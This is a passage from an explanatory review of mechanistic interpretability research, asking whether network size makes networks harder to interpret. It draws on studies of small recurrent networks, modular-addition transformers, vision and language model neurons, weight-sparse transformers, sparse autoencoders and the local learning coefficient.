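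Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 measures how far the latest input falls below the maximum. Unit 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the input just before the latest one, and unit 1 leaves out the input before that. These leave-one-out maxima help find the second-largest number, because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other doesn't change it.

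Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. It has 22 units and, counting every weight, 22 + 484 + 220 = 726 parameters. ARC can explain this network, even though it has more units and more parameters than the one ARC cannot explain, which has the same architecture and does the same task.

The trained network does not seem to be a compressed copy of the hand-built one. ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in its own design, and most of the 11 unexplained units are densely connected. Its descriptions of the other five are approximate, and the errors become more significant for the more complex units. ARC considers its account incomplete because it could not turn these findings into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. It expects such an estimate to require combining circuit analysis with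 the symmetry method, with an algorithm doing most of the analysis.

### Attempts since the release

Some readers of ARC's post tried to explain the network. Martin Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, which raised the accuracy to 100% and made the network's behaviour much easier to follow. He found that the hidden state moves along a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert its angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller shift in the state, about a quarter of the size, shows whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Disabling almost any unit greatly reduced the accuracy, so the network seems to use all of them.

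Keane also noticed that the pattern of active units is fairly stable after a large input, so he could multiply the remaining steps together into a single matrix and study it with ordinary linear algebra. Each pair of positions that the two numbers can occupy has its own matrix, which makes 90 for a sequence of ten. Each matrix is simple for its size. When the largest number came first, three directions accounted for 94–98% of the variation in the network's scores, and when it came second, a single direction accounted for 87–93%.

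Keane describes his account as lengthy and incomplete. It also cannot explain the 95.3% accuracy, as ARC wants, because it covers only the simplified case in which the other eight inputs are zero. The network made no mistakes in that case, so those inputs must contribute to its mistakes on ordinary sequences. Another reader found that the largest and second-largest inputs seen so far predict the activity of four units very well, but fitted this relationship to recorded activity and only partly traced it back to the weights.

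ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights. The method starts with the probability distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so their sum roughly follows a bell curve. The method tracks the most important departures from that curve.

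For networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, the best versions were more accurate than sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation. Some matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code. Each of these networks has 327,680 weights and 1,024 ReLUs. ARC can thus meet its sampling test for a network with about 760 times as many parameters and 64 times as many units as the one it cannot explain.

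The method depends on the weights being random. Training can create relationships between units that a near-bell-curve description leaves out, and ARC expects these to be much harder to handle. It hopes that extra information, updated throughout training, could identify which relationships the method should follow. The technical paper behind this work, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that a mechanistic method with access to the history of how the parameters were selected can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour.

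The small trained networks were still an open problem in August 2026, when Hilton (2026) described them in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* as remarkably challenging to interpret fully. *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, separates two assumptions behind the work. The first is that every pattern in a network's behaviour has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less likely than not.

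### A much larger network with a known algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained on modular addition. Their main network adds numbers modulo 113, so sums wrap around at 113. It has one block of width 128, with 512 ReLU neurons. The block has about 197,000 parameters by the standard formula, and the embeddings, output weights and smaller terms bring the total to about 227,000.

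The network represents each number as an angle. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the angles for a and b using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

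If the network used a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer and about 0.01 for this wrong one. The network uses a handful of frequencies, so a wrong answer that scores well on one scores badly on others.

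Nanda and colleagues say that they fully reverse engineered this algorithm. Networks trained on this task show grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after they have learned the training examples. Using measures based on the algorithm, the researchers could watch its circuit form gradually before the improvement appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

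Even with the algorithm known, part of the network remained unexplained. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the earlier work described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turned one into the other. The MLP holds more than half of the network's parameters and all its ReLUs. Its output can be checked for every possible input, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, but Yip and colleagues argue that this check provides no understanding of how the MLP works.

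Later research also showed that networks can solve the same task in different ways. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called the original method the "clock" and found another, which they called the "pizza". As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains, the clock has to multiply the representations of the two numbers, while the pizza simply adds them. Averaging the two cosines gives

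½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the average of the sines has the same form. The MLP then has to double the angle w(a + b)/2. The first factor is a weakness of this method, because it is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle.

Yip and colleagues explained how the MLP doubles the angle in pizza networks with 512 neurons that add modulo 59. Each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle φ, and its effect on the scores is a wave shifted by 2φ. The values of φ are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. With s for w(a + b)/2, the area is

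∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c))

over one full turn, which has exactly the form that the algorithm needs. They also found that the networks use secondary frequencies, each twice a main one, which work well for pairs where the main frequency is weak.

This explanation becomes more accurate with more neurons, provided they remain evenly spread, because thinner rectangles follow a curve more closely. The formula for infinitely many neurons is much shorter than a description of 512 separate ones. Yip and colleagues used the formula to derive limits on the MLP's error from the weights, without running the MLP on every pair of numbers. They counted a limit as informative if it was below 100% of the quantity being approximated, which is a weaker test than ARC's. The explanation applies to pizza networks, not to the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

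The high-level description may still change. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are both approximate versions of a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. If this is right, two networks that looked different at the level of their neurons carry out the same, more abstract algorithm.

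### Small networks that can be read from a plot

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses networks to explain the behaviour of animals and people. In one experiment, monkeys repeatedly chose between two options. One gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swapped without warning. The researchers trained a recurrent network to predict each monkey's next choice from its earlier choices and rewards. Psychologists usually make such predictions with hand-designed formulas, such as reinforcement learning models, which raise or lower the estimated value of an option after each result.

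Most of the networks for animals had one to four gated recurrent units, which contain extra weights that control how much of the past they keep. Networks with one or two units had about 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models had two to ten. By parameter count, the networks should be much harder to interpret.

A network with one unit carries only one number from one trial to the next. Ji-An and colleagues convert this number into the log odds of choosing the first option, so that 0 means no preference and 2 means an 88% chance of choosing it. They plot this preference on the horizontal axis and its change after a trial on the vertical axis. There are two options, and each can be rewarded or not, so four curves show everything the network can do. The curves are equally easy to read whether two parameters or 40 determine their shape.

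For one monkey, the curves showed that unrewarded trials moved its preference towards indifference, whereas a model based on ideal statistical reasoning would have treated a missing reward as evidence for the other option. The curves also bent in a way no classical model had predicted, which suggests that the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

With two units, the plot becomes a field of arrows showing how the pair of numbers changes. The researchers found that, after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards that of the other option instead of towards zero. When they added this rule to a classical model, the model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network did. This is good evidence that they read the plot correctly, because someone else could use the rule without the network.

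Ji-An and colleagues mainly compare models by their number of dynamical variables, the quantities that change from trial to trial. These variables hold all of a model's information about the past, while the parameters determine how the variables change. The smallest number of variables needed for the best predictions is also an estimate of how many separate things the animal keeps track of. A parameter count would not provide this estimate, because the count depends heavily on whether the designer chose a flexible network or a fixed formula.

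The extra parameters could have given the networks an unfair advantage in fitting the data, so the researchers tested every model on trials it had not seen. Networks with a given number of units predicted animals' choices better than every classical model with the same number of variables. Because the networks were more flexible, they needed more data. Each animal had to provide 500 to 3,000 trials before its network did better than the classical models, unless the researchers first trained a larger network on many animals and used it to train the smaller one.

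The method works best when there are very few variables. Networks for human tasks did best with 5 to 20 units, which is too many dimensions to plot together. For those networks, the researchers approximated the changes with linear equations, which can hide details that a plot would show. They treat the number of variables and the flexibility of the update rule as complementary measures of complexity, so a network with few variables can still have a complex update rule.

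### Size, regularity and the standard of explanation

The networks differ in several ways at once:

| Network | Parameters | Nonlinear units | What researchers have explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of two numbers | 10 | 2 | Its accuracy, from the weights |
| Second-largest of three | 32 | 4 | Its accuracy, approximately |
| One monkey's choices | About 40 | 1 | Its response to every result |
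| Second-largest of ten | 432 | 16 | Five units, approximately |
| Second-largest of ten, built by hand | 726 | 22 | Its design |
| Addition modulo 113 | About 227,000 | 512 | Its algorithm |
| Random weights | 327,680 | 1,024 | Its average output |

The three trained AlgZoo networks are the best evidence that size matters, because they have the same architecture and ARC judged them by the same standard. They became harder to explain as the number of parameters rose from 10 to 432. But the sequences also became longer, and the number of unit evaluations per run rose from 4 to 12 to 160, so these cases cannot show whether the difficulty came from more parameters, more units or more steps. ARC attributes the difficulty to the number of regions growing with depth, which suggests that the extra steps are responsible.

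Modular addition was probably easier to explain in large part because the task is regular. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b never changes the answer, and the network's waves reflect this, so one formula covers all 12,769 pairs. Finding the second-largest number is also a regular task, since reordering the inputs only reorders the possible answers. But a recurrent network receives its inputs one at a time and must remember early ones for longer than late ones. Keane needed a separate matrix for every pair of positions, which suggests that the trained network does not treat the positions alike. So a task that takes a few lines of code can produce a network for which no one has found an equally short description.

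The random networks are an extreme case of a different kind of regularity, in which the individual weights follow no pattern but a simple statistical description predicts the network's average behaviour well. They have not been trained, so they have no surprising performance to explain.

The contrast between 432 and 227,000 parameters looks larger than it is because the networks were held to different standards. If ARC had asked only what particular units do, it could have reported a partial success with the 432-parameter network. If Nanda and colleagues had required an estimate of accuracy from the weights alone, the unexplained MLP would have been a serious gap. The plots of the monkey networks would not meet ARC's standard either, because they come from running the networks and do not show how the weights produce the curves. But applying the same standard would not remove the whole difference,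 since the algorithm for modular addition accounts for the answer to every question, and nobody has described the 432-parameter network's method as completely.

### A microprocessor that people already understand

When an explanation of a trained network fails, it is hard to tell whether the network is too complicated or the methods are inadequate. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by testing methods from neuroscience on a device whose workings were known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. It has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches; GPT-2 Small has more than ten times as many MLP neurons. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor while the chip ran one of three video games.

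Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Some were necessary for all three games, some for none, and others for only one. Individual transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, and a game may depend on one of them for incidental reasons. A researcher who did not know the chip might have concluded that the transistors needed for only one game were specialised for Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the picture, although representing brightness was not their function.

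Other methods reduced the recordings to a few underlying patterns, some of which matched real signals, including the chip's clock. Engineers explain how the chip processes information as a hierarchy. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and memory registers, and these parts carry out a program's instructions. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure in the data but did not recover this hierarchy.

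The number of transistors can't have been the main obstacle, since people had designed the chip and could describe it in levels. Trained networks may not have a similar hierarchy, because engineers divide a chip into parts partly so that they can understand and test them, and training doesn't optimize for that. But the experiment shows that complete access to a small system, and the ability to disable any part of it, may not be enough to explain it. Hand-built networks such as ARC's 22-unit design allow a similar test of interpretability methods, because the correct explanation is known in advance.

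## Are larger trained networks harder to interpret?

The smallest networks that researchers have tried to explain each do one simple task. Networks trained on photographs or ordinary text come in many sizes, and several studies have compared them. Most of these studies score how well a person or program can describe individual units. Larger networks have usually scored no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, but the networks also differed in ways other than size.

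### Single units in image classifiers

There were reasons to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret. A network with more units has less need for superposition, so more of its units could have a single meaning. Networks trained on more images also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use features that people recognise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) on nine image classifiers, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, which had 89 million.

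More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 judged each of 767 units. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

Participants who saw photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder. Raising the number of training images from about 1 million to 400 million made little difference to the average. Computer-generated images designed to activate a unit were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with them.

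The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, and accuracy fell sharply. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not always easy to interpret in the repeated one.

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would have cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. For each new image, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating examples, minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The more the correct image's result exceeds the other image's, the closer the score is to 1. Across units, the program's scores had a correlation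 of 0.80 with human scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human scores allowed. The researchers also used the program to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, and new participants' results matched its predictions.

One study scored the readability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less readable units (the correlation was between −0.5 and −0.6). Much of the difference between networks seemed to come from a group of units that were close to unreadable, while the best units scored about the same in every network.

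Two of their other results suggest that size itself was not the problem. Units in wider layers tended to be more readable, which fits the idea that extra units reduce superposition. However, wider layers may also differ in other ways, such as their depth in the network. The researchers also tracked a single ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then fell while its accuracy kept improving, even though the number of parameters and units stayed the same. They tentatively suggest that training first produces detectors for simple features such as colours and shapes, then replaces them with detectors for more complex features that people find harder to recognise.

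*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a human study of large general-purpose vision models, included a pilot on how many units such comparisons need. The pilot tested 80 neurons from the model DINOv2, which had an average interpretability score of 0.556. The averages of random samples of ten of those neurons typically differed from this by about 0.03, and the averages of samples of 60 by about 0.006. When only a few units are tested per network, chance differences can therefore easily look like an effect of network size, or hide a small one.

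### Single neurons in language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both explaining neurons and scoring the explanations. GPT-4 reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short explanation. A model given only this explanation and other text then predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

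They applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on this work, adds that scores dropped steeply as the model being explained grew. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, but this may not be true of networks in general, because readability mostly rose with depth in the vision study.

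A comprehensible neuron may still score low because GPT-4 missed the right explanation. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and stronger explaining models scored higher. The neuron may also be the wrong thing to explain. Atkinson and Feucht describe how the researchers searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain. On a version of the test that included each unit's strongest examples, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Both came from the same network, so at least part of the neurons' low score came from the choice of what to explain.

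Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started with more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, and asked how many neurons were needed to detect each one. They used seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and all trained on the same text. For each feature and layer, they trained simple classifiers that could use at most k neurons, lowering k from 256 to 1. If a classifier works well with a single neuron, an inspector can look for the feature in one place.

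On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, which suggests that they are easier to inspect in this respect. But the trend varied by feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while those for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some features for simple properties of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for neurons dedicated to rarer features, but that they also split broad features into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouted text. Each of these neurons has a more specific meaning, but detecting capitals in general takes more of them.

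A readable neuron also explains less about a larger model. In the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing a French neuron raised it by only 0.2%.

It is also hard to be sure that a neuron has only one meaning. In a very large sample of text, 16 of the 20 examples that most strongly activated one neuron in the smallest model were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detected such words, but it also responded to many unrelated phrases. Bills and colleagues' method also based its explanations on the 20 strongest examples, so those explanations could miss a neuron's other meanings.

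### A circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters

Most early work on circuits used small models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the text of the correct answer to the matching letter. The table shows accuracy on a standard set of four-option questions, scored either on the letter the models chose or on the answer text to which they assigned the highest probability.

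| Parameters | Scored on the letter | Scored on the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the relevant knowledge but could not match it to an answer letter. Two of the three models lack this mechanism, so nobody can compare it across sizes. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that it appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard to learn.

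Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. The researchers calculated each one's direct contribution to the score of the correct letter. Of these 5,200 components, 45 (0.9%) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. Copying the outputs of these 45 from a second question, which had a different correct letter, recovered almost all of the model's performance on the second question. The tools for finding important components therefore worked on a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 Small.

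Explaining what those components do was harder. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. The researchers found that these heads partly represent a position in a list, such as "third item". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour. They treated each of the 13 MLPs in the set as a single component, without examining its neurons, and did not study how the model identifies the correct answer.

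### What else changes with size

To isolate the effect of size, a study would have to compare networks that differ only in size. In practice, larger networks are often newer, with different designs and training data. ConvNeXt-B is larger than GoogLeNet, for example, but also differs from it in all these respects. Researchers comparing such networks also had to choose units differently, taking them only from the last layers of each block in GoogLeNet and only from the MLPs in the vision transformers.

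The Pythia models avoid many of these problems because they share their training text and have similar designs. But a larger model trained on the same text is usually more accurate, so it may be harder to describe because it has learned more complex features rather than because it has more parameters. The ResNet-50 experiment shows that readability can fall as accuracy rises even when size is fixed.

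Average scores also don't show how much work it takes to interpret a whole network. GoogLeNet has roughly 7,000 units, while the 835 networks in the automated study average about 84,000. Even if every unit were equally easy to read, the average network would take about 12 times as long to go through as GoogLeNet.

Even a complete list of what every unit responds to would not explain the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could be preparing the model to capitalize the next word, or it could be helping to count sentences. To tell which, an inspector has to know what other parts of the network do with the neuron's output, so the connections between units matter at least as much as the units themselves.

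### Networks in which most weights are zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) directly tested the effect of the connections. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. This left each neuron connected to only a few other parts of the network, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

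After every training step, their program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept every weight at first, then gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if later steps made it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The program treated biases and embeddings the same way. The researchers also limited the activations, usually so that only a quarter at any point in the network could be nonzero.

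Most of their models had eight blocks and a width of 2,048. By the standard formula, those blocks have about 403 million parameters, so keeping one in 1,000 nonzero would leave about 403,000. The only part the researchers left full was an added table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers, which adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one. This table has about 4.2 million parameters, about ten times the number of nonzero weights in the example, but it is easy to interpret because each number concerns only one pair of tokens.

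To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, or deciding whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. For each task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, one number in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one of the numbers passed between layers. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data. A program then searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss on the task at 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

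Gao and colleagues measured each circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes, and took the geometric mean over the 20 tasks. They compared a weight-sparse model with a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at every level of task performance they required. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

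The 16-fold difference may partly reflect how Gao and colleagues counted edges. Their program removed nodes, not individual edges, so a dense circuit keeps every weight between its remaining nodes, including weights that hardly matter. For example, ten neurons that each read from 20 numbers have 200 edges in a dense model, even if 20 of those edges account for most of the effect. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that removing edges directly would be better.

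Gao and colleagues also spent about a day on each of three circuits to check that people could understand them. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have only 41 edges in total, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace it without already knowing the task.

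The circuit for lists is less tidy, but it led to a prediction. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 40 give 0.05, the same as one in 20. The model should therefore mistake a long enough nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the explanation led them to an error they had not known about.

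The most important comparison for parameter counting changed the total number of parameters and the number of nonzero ones separately:

| Change | Prediction of training text | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| More parameters in total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |

To make the second change, they widened the model without adding layers. Doubling the width halves the number of nonzero weights per neuron. The wider model can also represent more functions, because its nonzero weights can go in about four times as many places. Specifying the position of each nonzero weight therefore takes about two more bits.

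The wider model has smaller circuits and predicts text better, even though it should be harder to inspect by either of the usual counts, since it has more parameters and more nonlinear units. Counting only nonzero parameters would not explain the difference, because that number stayed the same while the difficulty changed. The researchers designed the models to differ in one respect and tested them on the same tasks, which avoids the main weakness of comparisons between existing networks.

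The result depends on measuring difficulty by circuit size. Gao and colleagues also tried restricting each node in a circuit to two values, since a node that is either on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. By this measure, widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed tended to make circuits easier to interpret, although the results were noisy. Using fewer nonzero weights while keeping the total number of weights fixed usually made circuits harder to interpret, even though it made them smaller. Circuits for harder tasks still contained nodes with several meanings.

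*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. Weights that are zero need no explanation, so together with the explained weights they make up a large share of all the parameters. However, the same weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so an explanation based on one kind of text may not hold for another.

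### What weight-sparse models cost

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for multiplying blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think better software could make weight-sparse models more efficient, but never as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

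They therefore do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They instead trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and added layers, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second example worked less well, and both used a dense model with only four layers.

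Other designs may be easier to scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) added a module that represents human-understandable concepts to two types of language model, then trained versions across a 1,000-fold range of computation. All four of its measures of interpretability improved with scale, and the trend held reasonably well for a model with 8 billion parameters. This suggests that at least some forms of interpretability can improve as models grow if the designers plan for it, although the measures concern the added module and don't show that the rest of the model became easier to understand.

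### Features and edges in place of neurons

Researchers who study existing large models mostly look for features instead of explaining neurons. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers scaled sparse autoencoders up to models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and used language models to write explanations of millions of features.

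These features are often easier to describe than neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) found this for features that language models use to recall facts. In vision models, though, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference between the original units and those of two types of sparse autoencoder.

Researchers choose how many features the autoencoder can use, so the number of features is not a fixed property of the model. Using more does not necessarily make the result easier to read. *FADE* (2025) found that written descriptions fit the features of larger autoencoders less well, possibly because larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely. A slightly inaccurate description that is good enough for a broad feature could then miss a narrow one.

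To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how features affect one another. Anthropic studied this in 2025 using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce what the MLPs compute. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, with a node for each active feature and an edge for each direct effect of one feature on another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

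The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight, so that figure is not a share of everything the model does. Each graph also explains only one prompt. According to Gao and colleagues, connections measured across all prompts are too noisy to give clean circuits, and the original graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. Later work at Anthropic made progress on attention, but the explanations still usually involve many heads.

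The graphs can also be very large. Gao and colleagues describe earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoder features that needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour. Their own circuit has nine edges, but it is for a much simpler model and task, and each edge is a single weight rather than an effect between features, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

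Automation has made it much cheaper to describe features. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the same rate, 30 million features would cost about $26,000. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that automated methods assume the main obstacle is the number of things to describe. If that is right, larger models should become manageable as these tools improve. Gao and colleagues think a lack of simple components to describe limits automation more, so they see sparse circuits as a useful addition to it. They also consider a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

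## Which other measures might track the difficulty better?

Unlike the two raw counts, several newer measures depend on what a network has learned. They are based on how precisely training had to set the parameters, how long an explanation of the network would be, or how much work it takes to prove that the network performs well. Researchers developed some for other purposes, such as predicting how well a network will do on new data, and success there does not show that a measure tracks how hard a network is to interpret.

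### How precisely the parameters must be set

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter values give the same function. Suppose we accept any loss up to ε above that of the trained network. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter values, near the trained ones, that meet this standard. As ε approaches zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

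V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so the parameters can vary a lot without much harm.

Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, and a loss of x² + y². The loss is at most ε inside a circle of radius √ε, which has an area of πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If a network has d parameters and its loss curves upwards in every direction, the region where the loss is at most ε has a width proportional to √ε in each direction. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. Statisticians call such models regular. Since 2λ equals the number of parameters in a regular model, it can be read as an effective number of parameters.

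If the loss is x²y² instead, it is zero along both axes, and the acceptable region is a cross whose arms get thinner further out. Between −1 and 1 in each direction, its area is

4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The logarithm changes too slowly to affect the exponent, so λ is ½, half its value in the regular case. Reducing ε from 0.0001 to 0.000001 makes the circle's area 100 times smaller but the cross's area only about seven times smaller. A network that computes x·y·(input) has a loss like this when the correct output is always zero, because if either parameter is zero, the other can take any value without changing the output.

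The coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify good enough parameters when the tolerated loss is halved, because halving it reduces the acceptable volume by a factor of 2^λ. In a regular model, that is half a bit per parameter. Watanabe's theory corrects the BIC for models that are not regular by replacing the number of parameters in its penalty with 2λ.

*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) argues that the right way to compare trained networks is by their learning coefficients. Comparing weights is unreliable because very different weights can give the same function, and comparing behavior can miss differences that the available tests don't cover. Networks with different coefficients are different in kind, but networks with equal coefficients are not necessarily the same.

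Hoogland and van Wingerden also criticise measures based on curvature. The losses x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴ both have zero curvature in every direction at the origin, so effective dimensionality is zero for both, but λ is ½ for the first and ¼ for the second. Rescaling a ReLU unit can also change the effective dimensionality without changing λ.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained parameters, a program takes many small training steps with added noise and a gentle pull back towards the start. If the training data has n examples, the estimate is

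n × (average loss of the samples − loss at the start) / ln n.

The noise is strong enough that each parameter of a regular model adds about ½ to this figure, while parameters that can vary harmlessly add less. For instance, with a million examples, an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72, the same as for a regular model with 145 parameters.

Each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so the method works on networks far too large to explain. Lau and colleagues applied it to linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, to image classifiers and to language models.

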